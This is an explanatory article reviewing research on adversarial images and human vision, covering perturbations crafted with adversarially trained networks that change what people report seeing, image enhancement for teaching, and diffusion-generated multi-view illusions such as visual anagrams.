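The last two columns differ so much because participants counted as above chance even if they beat it only slightly. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser gets one right on average, so two matches were enough. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this measure, made up of the 26% who would get two or more matches and half of the 37% who would get exactly one. The observed 88% and 90% are far above that, but none of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

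Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they took ten of the AlexNet images and replaced the random alternative labels with ones that suited the picture as well as AlexNet's label did. For example, AlexNet had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the new alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected by chance. They had apparently been using colour and rough shape to rule out unsuitable labels, whereas the network was over 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 available.

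The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five images for each category, and a separate group of participants picked the most and least convincing image in each set. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both.

These two experiments use labels or images picked to make agreement easy or hard, so neither gives a typical rate. Dujmović and colleagues reduced this problem in a further experiment by generating new images resembling television static. They showed people three at a time and asked which one contained a given object. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. Another of their experiments used images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. With well-matched alternatives,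 people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so an image that fools many networks does not necessarily fool people.

Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* for the journal *eLife* under his own name, and his comments appear in the published reviews. He objected that he and Zhou had only set out to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable". He compared the two ways of measuring agreement to two ways of judging a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if most lose very little. He also quoted a message in which Nguyen conceded that the original phrase "might have been an overstatement".

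Firestone is right about that narrow claim, and the reanalysis supports it. The wider claim, that people and machines read such images alike, has much weaker support. Many of the images contain clues that help people choose the machine's label from a convenient list, but those clues wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to that label unprompted. Zhou and Firestone themselves thought it unlikely that their participants truly recognized most of the images. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can judge what an image resembles separately from what it shows, while a classifier can only pick the best label it has.

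The dispute bears only indirectly on the faint patterns in photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher these patterns at all, partly because the eye may not resolve them. The paired experiments of 2023 suggest that the visual system does pick up a little of them. Dujmović and colleagues considered the 2018 effect real but small, and compatible with their view that people respond to superficial features.

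### Later tests

No direct replication of the 2018 or 2023 study seems to have appeared by 2026. The first experiment in the 2023 paper presents the 2018 data again, so it doesn't count as a replication. A replication would need several hundred participants to have a good chance of detecting the smallest effect.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate almost 20,000 ambiguous digits and collected about 117,000 answers from 246 people. It looked for images that different people read differently, so it doesn't test whether a faint pattern can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test in which participants can press a "Cannot tell" button instead of guessing. Adding that button to the paired task would also be informative, but it might hide the effect, which depends on making people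 choose when they feel they have no reason to.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* is the closest recent work on the wider dispute. It found that classifiers agreed with people at chance level, but the study's design fixed that average in advance. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images on which two classifiers gave different answers, and 60 people then chose between those two answers. Exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with each choice, so the average over the four classifiers tested had to be about 50%, however human-like they were. The individual scores are more informative, and they ranged only from 48.6% to 51.3%, so no classifier matched people's choices much better than the others.

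A better measure comes from 17 other classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues' choice of answer options can't explain this gap, because people and classifiers chose between the same two. The gap may still be larger than usual, since images chosen to make two classifiers disagree are likely to be hard for similar classifiers too.

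## Stronger changes found with adversarially trained networks

The faint patterns that Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues made with ordinary classifiers changed fewer than one answer in ten. In 2023 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, three neuroscientists at MIT, ran a similar search on classifiers that they had trained to resist such changes. When they used the best of these networks as the surrogate, most participants named a different animal from the one in the original photograph. The preprint is titled *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, and the conference version is titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. A "wormhole" is a small image change that shifts a viewer's perception from one category to a very different one.

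### Training a network on its own mistakes

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training adds a step. Before the network learns from a photograph, a short search looks for the small change that raises the loss most, and the network then has to learn the correct label for the altered version. In symbols, training looks for

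$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the change and $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ for the largest change allowed in training. The weights keep shifting, so the program has to find new changes all the time, which makes training slow. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed about eight days on four graphics processors for each network. They trained three, with budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

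Adversarial training uses no data about human vision, so it isn't obvious why it should make a network a better stand-in for a person. One plausible explanation is that an ordinary classifier uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training makes those faint patterns unreliable, because a small change to the image can erase or fake them. A network that still does well must rely on features that are harder to fake, including the shapes and markings people use.

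Other researchers had already noticed that changes optimized against adversarially trained networks tend to look meaningful to people. DiCarlo's group had also found that neurons in the monkey visual system were about as sensitive to small image changes as the corresponding units of these networks. Adversarially trained networks are harder to fool than ordinary ones, but a change several times larger than those used in training still fools them. If the networks resemble human vision, people should have the same weakness, though nobody had found it.

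### The search and its budget

The surrogates were versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. To push an image away from its correct label $y$, the search looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

It starts with a photograph and repeats the step

$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{Proj}_\epsilon\Big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta_k),\,y\big)\Big)$$

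The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction in which a small further change raises the loss fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection, $\text{Proj}_\epsilon$, leaves the change alone if its length is within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Otherwise it shrinks the change to length $\epsilon$, so with a budget of 30 it would multiply a change of length 33 by 30/33. Once the change reaches the limit, the search can improve it only by altering its direction. This method is called projected gradient descent. To push the image towards a chosen category, the program sets $y$ to that category and subtracts the gradient, which lowers the loss. The searches took from 200 steps for the smallest budget to 2,000 for the largest, and no one edited the results by hand.

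Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Each image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change of length 30 that affects all of them equally moves each by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 of the 255 levels on the usual scale. The search doesn't have to spread the change evenly, though. If it leaves three quarters of the values alone, it can move the rest by about 39 levels each. It could also use the whole budget to turn 300 pixels from black to white.

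An all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart, and two typical photographs are about 130 apart. A budget of 30 is therefore less than a quarter of the distance between two such photographs. In the earlier work, Elsayed and colleagues let each value change by up to 32 levels, which for images of this size would permit a larger total length of about 49.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo chose 30 because random changes of that length hardly affect people. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, participants misnamed 11.6% of unaltered pictures and 13.4% of pictures with random noise of length 30. But people could do well on any number of tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to a change that someone had searched for, because with 150,528 values to vary, a random direction almost never leads towards anything recognizable.

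### What 119 people reported

The team recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons in random positions: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants had unlimited time to answer. They got feedback only on unaltered pictures, so the feedback didn't teach them which answers the alterations were meant to produce. Each session also included easy pictures of a blue circle or triangle. The team used mistakes on these to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected the results for it. The average rate was only about 5%, so the correction made little difference.

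One set of images was made with a network trained with a budget of 3. When the changes were optimized only to move an image away from its original category, about 90% of reports at a budget of 30 no longer matched that category. When they were optimized toward a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

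With nine buttons, people guessing at random would choose the target 11% of the time, but people who still saw the original animal would choose it much less often. In the noise experiment, 11.6% of answers to unaltered pictures were wrong, which averages about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong categories. The search raised the target's share of answers above 10% with a budget of only 9, or about 6 levels per value if spread evenly.

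The amount of adversarial training mattered, but more wasn't always better. The network trained with a budget of 1 was a clearly worse guide to people's answers. The one trained with a budget of 10 worked well but needed slightly larger changes for the same effect.

The photographs in the main test came from ImageNet, the large collection the networks were trained on. To check that the method didn't depend on this, the team repeated the targeted search from other starting points. The rate was 51% for pictures of the same nine kinds of animal from a different source and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. It was highest, at 70%, when the search started from noise, perhaps because there was no other animal to compete with the target. For some targets, though, the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

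The team also targeted nine new animals, such as koalas and octopuses, by changing images to move the network's internal response towards its average response to 60 photographs of each animal. This worked too, though less well on average. In another test, the team targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and people's answers were often split between them. These results don't show whether each viewer could see both animals, as in an ambiguous figure, or whether different viewers picked different ones.

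A follow-up with a smaller budget of 20 varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The share of answers outside the original category hardly changed. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a brief glimpse, but 800 milliseconds is still much less than the unlimited time people had to view the brightness illusions.

People typically needed about twice as much image change as a second network of the same design, trained from different random weights, before the same share of their answers changed. Some of this gap may be real human robustness. The rest may come from errors in the surrogate network, since a search that follows its gradient will use part of the allowed change on features that people don't respond to. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo therefore treat their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity, and expect even smaller changes to work once better models are used to find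 them.

The averages also don't show how much people agreed. A rate of 60% could mean that six in ten viewers chose the target for every picture, or that everyone chose it for six pictures in ten. The team required answers from at least two people for each picture, which is enough to compute an average but not to tell these cases apart. The team leaves open which wormholes everyone shares.

### Is a viewer who answers "dog" mistaken?

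The experiment counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the category of the original photograph. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo rightly put the word "errors" in quotation marks, since such an answer can describe the altered picture correctly. If the search has given a photographed cat a dog's muzzle and ears, a viewer who says "dog" has not been misled, because the original label no longer fits the picture.

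The team's blending baseline answers part of this objection. For comparison, they mixed each photograph with a randomly chosen picture from the target category and kept the total change within the same budget. For two photographs 130 apart, a change of 30 gives a mixture that is 77% cat and 23% dog, like a faint double exposure. Up to a budget of 30, people chose the target no more often than for unaltered pictures. By the paper's own ranking, blending needed a budget of 47 to raise the target's share above 10%, compared with 9 for the best network. (The ranking supposedly covered only budgets up to 30, so it isn't clear where the 47 comes from.)

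This shows that a method as crude as blending can't make the cat look like a dog within a budget of 30. It doesn't show that the network's pictures lack dog features. Blending uses most of its budget on the background, the lighting and the dog's position, whereas the search can use all of it on the parts that make an animal look like a dog. A skilled illustrator might do the same, so having someone repaint the cat by hand under the same limit would be a useful control, but the study didn't include one.

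Other evidence suggests that the pictures really do change. The paper says that, in the two-category images, the networks found creative ways to combine features that people can recognize. The effect also persists when people look for longer. If they had simply misread a cat, a longer look should have helped at least some of them correct the mistake. This persistence makes the effect more impressive, but also harder to call an error.

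*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about common attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs. People often gave the altered pictures a new label. The study argues that the old label no longer fits what people see, and that tests which still count it as correct make networks look worse than they are. It also describes people as fooled by these pictures, but if the new label is right, the people who chose it weren't fooled.

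The forced choice also makes the result harder to interpret, because people couldn't report a cat's body with a dog's face using any of the nine buttons. Asking for free descriptions with unlimited viewing would help. If people wrote "a dog", the picture would count as one of a dog for most purposes, but if they wrote "a cat with something odd about its face", the 60% would partly reflect the lack of a better button.

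Viewers could still be misled about the scene in front of the camera. Someone who takes the altered picture for an untouched photograph will falsely believe that a dog was there, but any competent photo editing can have the same effect. The more interesting result is that pictures of quite different animals can be much closer in pixel values than people had assumed, and that an adversarially trained network can be used to find the changes that turn one into the other. We learn something about human categories from this whether or not any viewer is mistaken.

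### Teaching people with the same search

The search can also run in the opposite direction and make a picture more typical of its true category. In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, used this to teach people to recognize unfamiliar things.

The researchers first tested the method on pictures of animals that people already knew. The program maximized the network's raw score for the correct category, again by projected gradient steps. Participants saw each picture for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They got 75% of the original pictures right and up to 84% of the enhanced ones, with a budget of 20. Three conventional tools for improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference to accuracy, although they changed the pictures more.

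The same raw score, technically called a logit, also predicts which unaltered pictures people will find hard. Talbot and colleagues' teaching method, Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement, uses the score both to choose pictures and to enhance them. Learners start with easy pictures that are strongly enhanced. Over eight training blocks, the pictures get harder and the enhancement budget, which starts at 8, halves with each block until the last two, which use unaltered pictures. The final test uses only unaltered pictures that the learners haven't seen before.

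The learners had to sort four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. In most experiments the categories had random Greek names, so prior knowledge couldn't help. For moths and lesions, the team also tested the parts of the method separately. The table shows the average share of correct answers in the final test, where guessing would give 25%.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
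|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods, easiest and strongest first | 60% | 47% |

The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are increases in the margin above chance. Moth learners, for example, went from about 22 percentage points above chance to about 35, an increase of 58%. The gain was 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. Training was 20% to 23% shorter because learners answered faster. Most groups had only about 30 people, and the combined method was not significantly more accurate than enhancement or shuffled selection alone.

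The second row of the table bears on the objection about dog features. These learners were given only enhancement, on randomly chosen pictures, and later did better with ordinary pictures, so the search must have emphasized something that real moths and lesions have. In one moth species, it enlarged a distinctive dark dot on each wing. If optimizing images against an adversarially trained network adds real moth features when the target is "moth", it probably adds real dog features when the target is "dog". The comparison isn't exact, since the 2023 images used a much larger budget and aimed for a false category.

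Enhancement can also mislead learners. In a pilot with larger budgets, benign moles tended to turn into smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out the contrast with melanoma, which often has an irregular border, but hides how varied real moles are. The lesion photographs also came mostly from people with pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement might make every melanoma look more like one on pale skin and pass the bias on to trainee doctors. They want this investigated before anyone uses the method in medical teaching.

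### How far the resemblance goes

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) supports the idea that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception. The study altered pictures as much as possible without affecting a network's response, then asked people to classify them. The correlations with human perception were high and significant for every adversarially trained network tested, but only for some of the ordinary ones.

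*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports the main contrary evidence. Even on pictures that Reznik and colleagues had designed to make two other classifiers disagree, each of the four adversarially trained classifiers matched people's choices only 65% to 72% of the time, while the majority answer of other viewers matched them about 86% of the time. Among the 17 classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures, the more robust ones didn't tend to match people's choices more often.

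Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images very close to natural photographs, and they made their pictures with an image generator that could move much further away. This is part of the explanation, but the 2023 study also used changes ten times as large as those in training, and people's answers still followed the network's.

The kind of training may also matter. The 2026 study used classifiers built to withstand changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in any single value. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo instead trained their networks with a limit on the total length of the change. When they tried networks trained with a limit on single values, the targeted changes had a significantly weaker effect on people. Repeating the 2026 experiment with networks trained with a limit on total length would show how much of the disagreement comes from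 this difference.

The two studies also require different amounts of agreement between the network and people. To change someone's answer, a search needs only one direction of image change on which the network and the person agree, and it can start from a photograph both recognize. Predicting people's answers to arbitrary odd pictures requires agreement on nearly all of them. A network could easily be good enough for the first task and poor at the second.

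### Steering neurons and individual viewers

More recent experiments have had narrower targets than viewers in general. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control particular neurons in three macaques. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects. On the first day, they measured the sites' responses to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses. They then used the network to alter new photographs in ways that should raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others.

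On the second day, the chosen activity rose by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times the size of the unwanted effects on other activity. The network had predicted a larger and more selective effect. It also predicted that no single pattern would work on every photograph, so the program has to compute a new change for each one.

The researchers could barely see the changes. They suggest that such images, perhaps delivered through augmented-reality glasses, could one day influence brain areas beyond vision without disturbing what people see. This is speculative, as they acknowledge, because the study didn't measure what the monkeys perceived or how they behaved, and it covered only ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons.

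*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* tailored images of digits to individual people, and it improved its surrogate networks with human answers instead of adversarial training. Eighteen participants each named about 500 ambiguous digits, and the team tuned a separate network to each person's answers. For each pair of people, a diffusion model then generated new digits that one person's network classified as, for example, a 3 and the other's as a 7. The share of digits for which the pair gave the two intended answers, in either order, rose by only about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those digits, the share for which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. A few hundred answers per person were thus enough to capture some of how that person differs from others, but the digits were ambiguous to begin with, so the result falls far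 short of making someone misread a clear 3.

In 2023 Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo warned that their findings could help malicious actors "subtly and non-consensually disrupt the perception of humans". They called for defences and for work on uses that people consent to, such as faster visual learning, which was later the subject of L-WISE.

For a single photograph, their method gives a malicious actor little that ordinary editing doesn't. The altered cat looks like a dog, and anyone who has the original can see the difference. A change that viewers don't notice but that strongly affects what they think or do would be much more worrying, but none of these experiments has produced one. The monkey study comes closest, and Gaziv and colleagues name tests of perception and behaviour as an important next step.

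## Pictures that show different things when turned or rearranged

In 2023 researchers began using text-to-image diffusion models to make pictures that show two different things, depending on their orientation. One looks like an old man, but when flipped top to bottom it looks like people around a campfire.

Artists have made such pictures for centuries. Giuseppe Arcimboldo painted a basket of fruit in 1590 that becomes a face when turned upside down, and a German humour magazine printed the famous duck that is also a rabbit in 1892. Every shape has to work in both pictures, so an artist who improves the face may spoil the fruit, and has to keep turning the canvas to check. The programs described here work in much the same way, but use a diffusion model to check each view.

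### Optimizing printed images for several arrangements

In *Diffusion Illusions*, Burgert, Li and colleagues (2023) call the printed images "prime images" and the images a viewer sees once the prints are arranged "derived images". Each derived image has its own text prompt, and the program searches for prime images whose derived images all match their prompts.

In the simplest case there is one prime image and two derived images, the print upright and the print turned by 180 degrees. The other two kinds use transparent sheets on a bright background. In a "rotation overlay", one sheet lies on top of another and shows a new picture after each quarter turn, so two prints give four pictures. In a "hidden overlay", four sheets each show an ordinary picture, and stacking them reveals a fifth. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the shares of light that the sheets let through at one point, the stack lets through

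$$d_5 = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

The multiplication helps explain how four ordinary pictures can hide a fifth. The stack passes 41% of the light where every sheet passes 80%, but only 13% where every sheet passes 60%. A modest difference in each sheet therefore becomes a more than threefold difference in the stack.

The search uses two losses, one after the other. For the first, score distillation, the program takes a derived image $d_i$, adds random noise $\eta$ to it, and asks the diffusion model $F$ to estimate that noise, given the prompt $t_i$ and the noise level $\tau$:

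$$\hat\eta = F(d_i + \eta,\ \tau,\ t_i), \qquad L_i = \lVert \eta - \hat\eta \rVert_1$$

If $d_i$ already looks like its prompt, the model can separate the picture from the noise, and its estimate of the noise is close. If the prompt is "a dog" and part of the picture doesn't fit a dog, the model tends to treat that part as noise too. The difference between the estimate and the real noise gives a direction in which to change the picture. The program passes this difference back through the arrangement, for example by turning it 180 degrees, and adjusts the prime image. It doesn't have to differentiate the diffusion model, which would take much more computation.

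Burgert and colleagues invented the second loss, the dream target loss, which works with whole pictures. The program adds noise to each derived image and lets the diffusion model remove it under the prompt. This gives a target $z_i$, a cleaner version of what the image was becoming. The program then moves the derived images towards their targets in about 1,000 small steps, using the squared difference between pixels plus a measure of how well local structure matches. The targets for the upright and the inverted picture rarely agree, so the result is a compromise, which the program uses to make new targets before repeating the process. By default, it runs 500 steps of score distillation, then eight rounds of dream targets. For hidden overlays, the hidden picture counts three times as much as each of the others.

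Burgert and colleagues represent each prime image as a small network that turns a position into a colour, much like the networks that Sinapayen and Watanabe evolved for motion illusions. In early experiments, the search edited pixels directly, and the fifth picture ended up hidden in very fine detail. This looked good on a screen, but the smallest error in printing or stacking destroyed it. The team then printed images made with the networks on transparent sheets and photographed the illusions working. Printers still shift the colours, so the effect can be weaker than on screen.

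### Averaging the estimates of several views

In *Visual Anagrams*, Geng, Park and Owens (2023) use a simpler method that needs no separate optimization. They change how a diffusion model ordinarily makes a picture. They call the results visual anagrams because the pixels, like the letters of an anagram, form something new when rearranged.

The process starts with pure noise. At each step, the program makes one copy of the half-finished image for every view, where a view is a fixed transformation such as a quarter turn. It gives each transformed copy to the diffusion model together with the prompt for that view, and the model estimates the noise. The program undoes the transformation on each estimate so that they all line up again, averages them, and removes some of the averaged noise from the image. With $N$ views $v_i$ and prompts $y_i$, the combined estimate for the image $x_t$ at step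 $t$ is

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{-1}\big(\epsilon_\theta(v_i(x_t),\, y_i,\, t)\big)$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, and one view leaves them alone while the other swaps them. For the unchanged image, the model estimates noise of 0.4 in the left pixel and −0.2 in the right. For the swapped copy, with the other prompt, it estimates 0.0 and 0.6. Swapping these back gives 0.6 and 0.0, so the average of the two estimates is 0.5 for the left pixel and −0.1 for the right.

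Repeating the averaging over many steps probably prevents a double exposure, with a faint rabbit on top of a faint duck. At each step, the model starts from the averaged image produced by the previous one, and under the prompt "rabbit" it changes the existing blobs to look more like a rabbit. A dark spot that already suits one reading is easier to reuse than to remove. Geng and colleagues published an image with three views in which the same spot is a teddy bear's nose, a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

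For each estimate, the program also uses a standard trick called classifier-free guidance. It runs the model with the prompt and again with no prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon^{\text{CFG}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the picture follow its prompt more closely. Geng and colleagues used values between 7 and 10 and took 30 to 100 steps per picture.

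### Why the view must leave the noise as it was

This method can't use every transformation. During training, the diffusion model has only seen images of the form

$$x_t = a\,x_0 + b\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is a clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that depend on the step. The noise in every pixel has a variance of 1 and is independent of the noise in the others. If a view produces a different kind of noise, the model gets an input unlike any it has learned to handle.

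Suppose the view is a matrix $A$ that multiplies the list of pixel values. Because this operation is linear, it acts on the picture and the noise separately:

$$A x_t = a\,(A x_0) + b\,(A\epsilon)$$

The weights stay right, so only the new noise $A\epsilon$ needs checking. Its mean is still zero. Its covariance matrix, which lists the variance of every pixel and how each pair varies together, is

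$$\operatorname{Cov}(A\epsilon) = A\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\epsilon^{\top}]\,A^{\top} = AA^{\top}$$

For the noise to look as it did in training, $AA^{\top}$ must be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A square matrix with this property is called orthogonal.

For two pixels, the swap passes this test:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

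Both variances are still 1 and the pixels are still independent, since exchanging two independent random numbers changes nothing about their statistics. But suppose the view replaces the first pixel with the sum of both and leaves the second alone:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first pixel now has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1, so the noise is uneven. The two pixels also share a component, which gives them a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The model may treat such shared variation as part of the picture.

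Any reordering of pixels is orthogonal, for the same reason that the swap is. Reorderings include flips, quarter turns, rearranging jigsaw pieces into a second picture, and rotating only an inner circle of the picture. Sliding each column of pixels by a different amount is also a reordering, and it roughly skews the picture. Changing the picture to its negative also works if zero represents middle grey, because reversing the sign of the noise doesn't change its statistics.

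Geng and colleagues also tried views that break the rule. To recreate The Dress, they used the prompts "a photo of a black and blue dress" and "a photo of a white and gold dress", and a view that multiplied the colour values by constants, as a camera does to correct for the light. Multiplying noise by a constant $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, and the resulting picture had spots. They suspect the model treated the strongest noise as parts of the picture. In another attempt, they turned the inner circle by 45 degrees. The turned pixels no longer fell on the grid, so the program calculated each new pixel as a mixture of four neighbours. Adjacent mixtures shared some pixels, which correlated their noise, and the picture failed.

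The condition only concerns what the model can process. To test it, Geng and colleagues used a random orthogonal matrix with 16,384 rows and columns as a view. Both versions of the image came out roughly as the prompts described, at lower quality. No viewer could perform this transformation by hand or eye, because it mixes thousands of values into every new one. Scrambling 4,096 small patches of a picture only reorders them, but even that is at the edge of what people can appreciate. The results are recognizable though poor, and nobody could discover the second picture by rearranging the first.

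### Turning pixels and turning codes

Stable Diffusion compresses a picture into a grid of codes, each of which describes a small patch. It removes noise from these codes instead of from pixels, then converts them back into a picture. Matthew Tancik used it for a proof of concept earlier in 2023, in which the program alternated between views from one step to the next instead of averaging them.

Rotating the grid of codes moves each patch to its new place but doesn't turn the patch's contents. It is like rotating a tiled floor by carrying each tile to its new position without turning it. A line that ran across several tiles becomes a row of short strokes, each at right angles to the row. To get straight lines in both views, the model has to draw a thatched pattern with strokes in both directions.

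Geng and colleagues avoided this by using DeepFloyd, the pixel-based model that Gomez-Villa's group later used for colour illusions. They applied the views while the model generated a 64 by 64 pixel image and again while it enlarged the image to 256 by 256. The final enlargement, to 1,024 by 1,024, used a model that works on codes instead of pixels, so they ran it without applying the views, using only the prompt for the untransformed view. They reported that this didn't make the other views worse.

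Some compressed models are attractive because they need only a few steps. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) identifies two problems in making anagrams. The views can pull the layout of the picture in different directions, especially in these models, and each prompt can weaken the other's effect. *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats the same conflict like training one system for several tasks, where progress on one can hold back another.

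### Scores from a network, not from viewers

To score their pictures, Geng and colleagues used CLIP, a network that converts images and captions into lists of numbers so that a matching pair gets similar lists. They calculated two scores. Alignment is the similarity between a view and its prompt, taking whichever view is worse, so that a perfect duck can't make up for a poor rabbit. Concealment measures how well CLIP can tell which prompt belongs to which view. If $S$ is the table of similarities between all $N$ views and prompts, the score is

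$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(S/\tau)\big)$$

The softmax turns similarities into probabilities, the trace adds up the probabilities of the correct pairs, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. With two views, a score of 0.5 means that CLIP can't distinguish them.

The team compared three methods on vertical flips, with ten pictures for each pair of prompts. Forty-five pairs combined the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and another 50 combined styles and subjects that the team chose by hand. The table gives the averages.

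| Prompts and score | Score distillation | Tancik's method | Visual Anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alignment | 0.225 | 0.278 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, concealment | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.624 |
| Chosen by hand, alignment | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.275 |
| Chosen by hand, concealment | 0.501 | 0.545 | 0.574 |

The first column represents Burgert and colleagues' method. Geng and colleagues describe it only as score distillation, so the comparison may leave out the dream targets. Generating ten pictures per pair with this method took more than a week of computing time on a graphics card. The concealment score of 0.501 means that CLIP could hardly distinguish the upright picture from the flipped one.

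Averaging matters less than the table suggests. When Geng and colleagues replaced only the averaging in their system with Tancik's method of alternating between views, average alignment fell from 0.255 to 0.252 and concealment from 0.567 to 0.560. For the best tenth of pictures, alternating scored 0.001 higher in alignment. Most of the advantage over Tancik's version must therefore come from something else, probably the switch to DeepFloyd. The team did find that averaging looked better with four views, where alternating gives each view only a quarter of the steps.

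They also tried telling the model what to avoid, using "a cat" for the view that should show a dog. This raised concealment from 0.567 to 0.576 but lowered alignment to 0.24. Dogs and cats both have fur, four legs and a tail, so avoiding everything catlike makes it hard to draw a dog.

The paper reports no test with human viewers, and it is hard to tell how much more often people would recognize the rabbit after a gain of 0.02 in alignment. A high score means that the picture works for another network, CLIP. CLIP and the diffusion model both learned from captioned pictures, so they could share errors that people don't make.

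Burgert and colleagues also relied on CLIP for their main comparison, along with a network that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. Their "independence" score is similar to concealment but reports the worst match in a set instead of the average. They say it indicates how hard it would be for people to guess the hidden picture from one sheet. Their method beat the baseline on everything except variety, but the baseline was easy to beat because it was a diffusion model that got only one step of score distillation. The choice of prompts affected the scores far more than the choice between four versions of the method, which is a more useful finding.

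Geng and colleagues also found that prompts that seemed easy failed repeatedly, while some that seemed hopeless worked very well. Paintings and drawings succeeded more often than photographs, perhaps because a painter's style tolerates more odd shapes. Human faces also did well. Most of the pictures in the paper are hand-picked, though it also prints random samples for selected prompts. In some of those, one subject dominates and the other is hard to find. Occasionally the model paints the two subjects side by side, one of them upside down, instead of combining them. Geng and colleagues were surprised that this was rare. They guess that diffusion models tend to put the subject in the centre, which forces the two to share the space.

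### Mirrors and solid objects

A flat mirror only flips a picture, which *Visual Anagrams* can handle. A curved mirror stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others. Where it squeezes, several pixels merge into one, and the noise changes as it did in the example with the sum. Geng and colleagues list stretches and changes of perspective among the views their method can't handle.

Solid objects are a further difficulty for the averaging method, which has to undo each view at every step. Photographs of a statue from the front and from the side show different parts of its surface, so rearranging one cannot produce the other. It is unclear what undoing a view would mean here, because a single photograph leaves out the far side of the statue.

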